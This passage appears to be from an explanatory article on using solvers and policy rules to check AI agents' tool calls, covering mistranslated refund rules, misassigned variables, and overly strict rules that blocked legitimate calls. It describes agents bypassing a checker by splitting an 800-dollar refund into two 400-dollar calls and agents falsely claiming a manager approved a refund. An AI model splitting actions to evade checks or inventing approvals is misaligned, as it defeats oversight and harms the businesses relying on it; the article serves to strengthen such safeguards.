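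Predictions also get worse over longer tasks. *R-WoM* (Mei, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that language models predict the next state of a computer well, but their performance falls rapidly when they have to plan a full procedure. *From Word to World* (2025) reported better results for models trained specifically for simulation, which kept track of a text-based world over many steps, though this depended on how complex the world was and how well the training data covered it.

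The simulator is also limited by the information it receives. *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (2026) points out that the state of a realistic system may be too large for a single prompt, so relevant evidence can be left out. If the company refunded the order last week but the prompt doesn't include that record, the simulator will probably predict an ordinary refund, and the customer will get paid twice.

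### From policy to formula

A solver's verdict follows from the formulas it receives. It has no access to what the writers of the policy meant, so it cannot correct a formula that misstates the policy. Suppose a language model reverses the refund rule:

```
intended:   amount > 500  →  approved
reversed:   approved  →  amount > 500
```

The reversed formula is true for an unapproved refund of 800 dollars, so the checker allows the call. The checker would also block an approved refund of 300 dollars, although the solver evaluates the formula correctly in both cases.

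Smaller errors are easy to miss. AWS has a separate product for tool calls, which uses a rule language called Cedar. According to AWS, the product intercepts every call through its gateway and evaluates it outside the agent's own code. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example in which refunds "are limited to $500 or less", but the Cedar rule requires the amount to be less than 500, so it blocks a refund of exactly $500 that the stated limit allows.

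Yu and colleagues at the company Corners counted how often such translations go wrong. A language model proposed 79 rules from an airline's policy and 53 from a retailer's, including many duplicates. Of these, 29 airline rules (37 per cent) and 7 retail rules (13 per cent) could not work as written. For example, the retailer's policy required the agent to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. The language model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools that perform authentication. Other rules required the customer's confirmation just to look something up, or depended on arguments that the tool did not have.

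A simple program can find these defects by comparing each rule with the list of tools and their arguments, but it can't tell whether a workable rule matches the policy. One telephone company's policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The language model produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue. Yu and colleagues found this error by applying the rules to recordings of an agent working without a checker. The rule would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in conversations that had ended successfully. This method exposes rules that are much too strict, but it misses rules that are too lenient because they refuse nothing.

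After these corrections, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. By the company's own figures, the rules reduced the share of data-changing calls that were forbidden from 66.3 to 2.6 per cent for the airline and from 30.8 to 6.9 per cent for the retailer. The airline agent also made fewer data-changing calls overall, 116 instead of 353.

Solvers can help find translation errors if they have two or more formal statements to compare. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) describes an automatic check for rules that contradict each other. *MANTRA* (2026) uses a solver to compare a formal description of how the tools work with one of what the agent must do, and to search for a series of calls on which the two conflict. In An and colleagues' study, the solver found a contradiction between two formulas translated from an airline's refund rules. One denied refunds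 to everybody who had not travelled on a flight that operated, and the other granted them to passengers who had been refused boarding. The translation had missed that the second rule was an exception to the first.

But if every translation contains the same misreading, comparing them won't reveal a contradiction. Comparing three translations instead of using one reduced the wrong approvals in An and colleagues' main test from 27 to 10. It also nearly halved the share of correct answers that the service approved, from 28.0 to 14.9 per cent.

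Some errors come from the policy itself. The airline's document offered a refund for a delay of at least five hours but did not make clear whether this included passengers who had travelled anyway, which only the airline can settle. After people spent several hours correcting the formulas for this policy, the service approved 20 of 44 correct answers, up from 11, and none of 18 incorrect ones, down from 2. The test was small, and the people had used some of its questions while correcting the formulas.

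### From the situation to facts

Even a correct formula can give the wrong result if `amount` or `approved` is supplied incorrectly. If the refund tool counts in cents, a call with `amount = 800` is a refund of 8 dollars, and the checker wrongly blocks it. If the tool excludes delivery costs but the policy includes them, a refund slightly above the limit can pass.

When a language model assigns values to variables, the values depend on how it interprets the variables' names. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks concepts* calls the written description of each variable "the single most important factor in translation accuracy". "The refund amount" would be a poor description here because it doesn't specify the currency or whether delivery costs are included. AWS advises users to test the rules and the translation separately, which at least shows which of the two contains an error.

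A checker also needs reliable sources for its facts, because an agent may write that a manager has approved a refund when no manager has. Yu and colleagues' checker therefore ignores the agent's own claims and takes facts only from the results of real tool calls and from what the user writes. A customer's message is the right source for the customer's own consent, but not for a manager's approval, which should come from an approval record.

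When a fact is missing, some rules block an action and others allow it, as in Arkin's governor. Yu and colleagues' program therefore favours rules of the form "block unless approved" for clauses about authorisation and confirmation, so that a lost record blocks a legitimate refund rather than allowing a forbidden one.

### Rules nobody wrote

After a refusal, the agent has to do something else. In the system described in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), the language model generates calls until a solver accepts one or the number of attempts runs out. For the refund, the next attempt might be a request for approval. It might also be a refund of 400 dollars, followed by another of 400. Each is below the limit, so the customer receives 800 dollars without any approval and no check fails. A rule about the total would prevent this:

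```
refund and total_refunded_on_order + amount > 500  →  approved
```

A solver can apply this rule easily, but it had no reason to produce it from the original one, which is about single refunds.

Wang and colleagues' tests give a rough idea of how much rules written by a language model can miss. In the robot tasks, rules written by OpenAI's o1 model caught only 70.96 per cent of the hazards, though 95.56 per cent of what they flagged was hazardous. In driving, they prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. Some of these failures may come from badly written rules rather than missing ones.

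According to AWS, Cedar denies any call that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids a call overrides one that permits it. If the company adds a tool for closing accounts and nobody writes a rule for it, the agent cannot use it. This blocks actions that nobody considered, but Cedar will still allow a permitted action in circumstances that the rule's writer overlooked. For example, it would allow a second refund of 300 dollars for an order the company has already refunded, because the amount is below 500.
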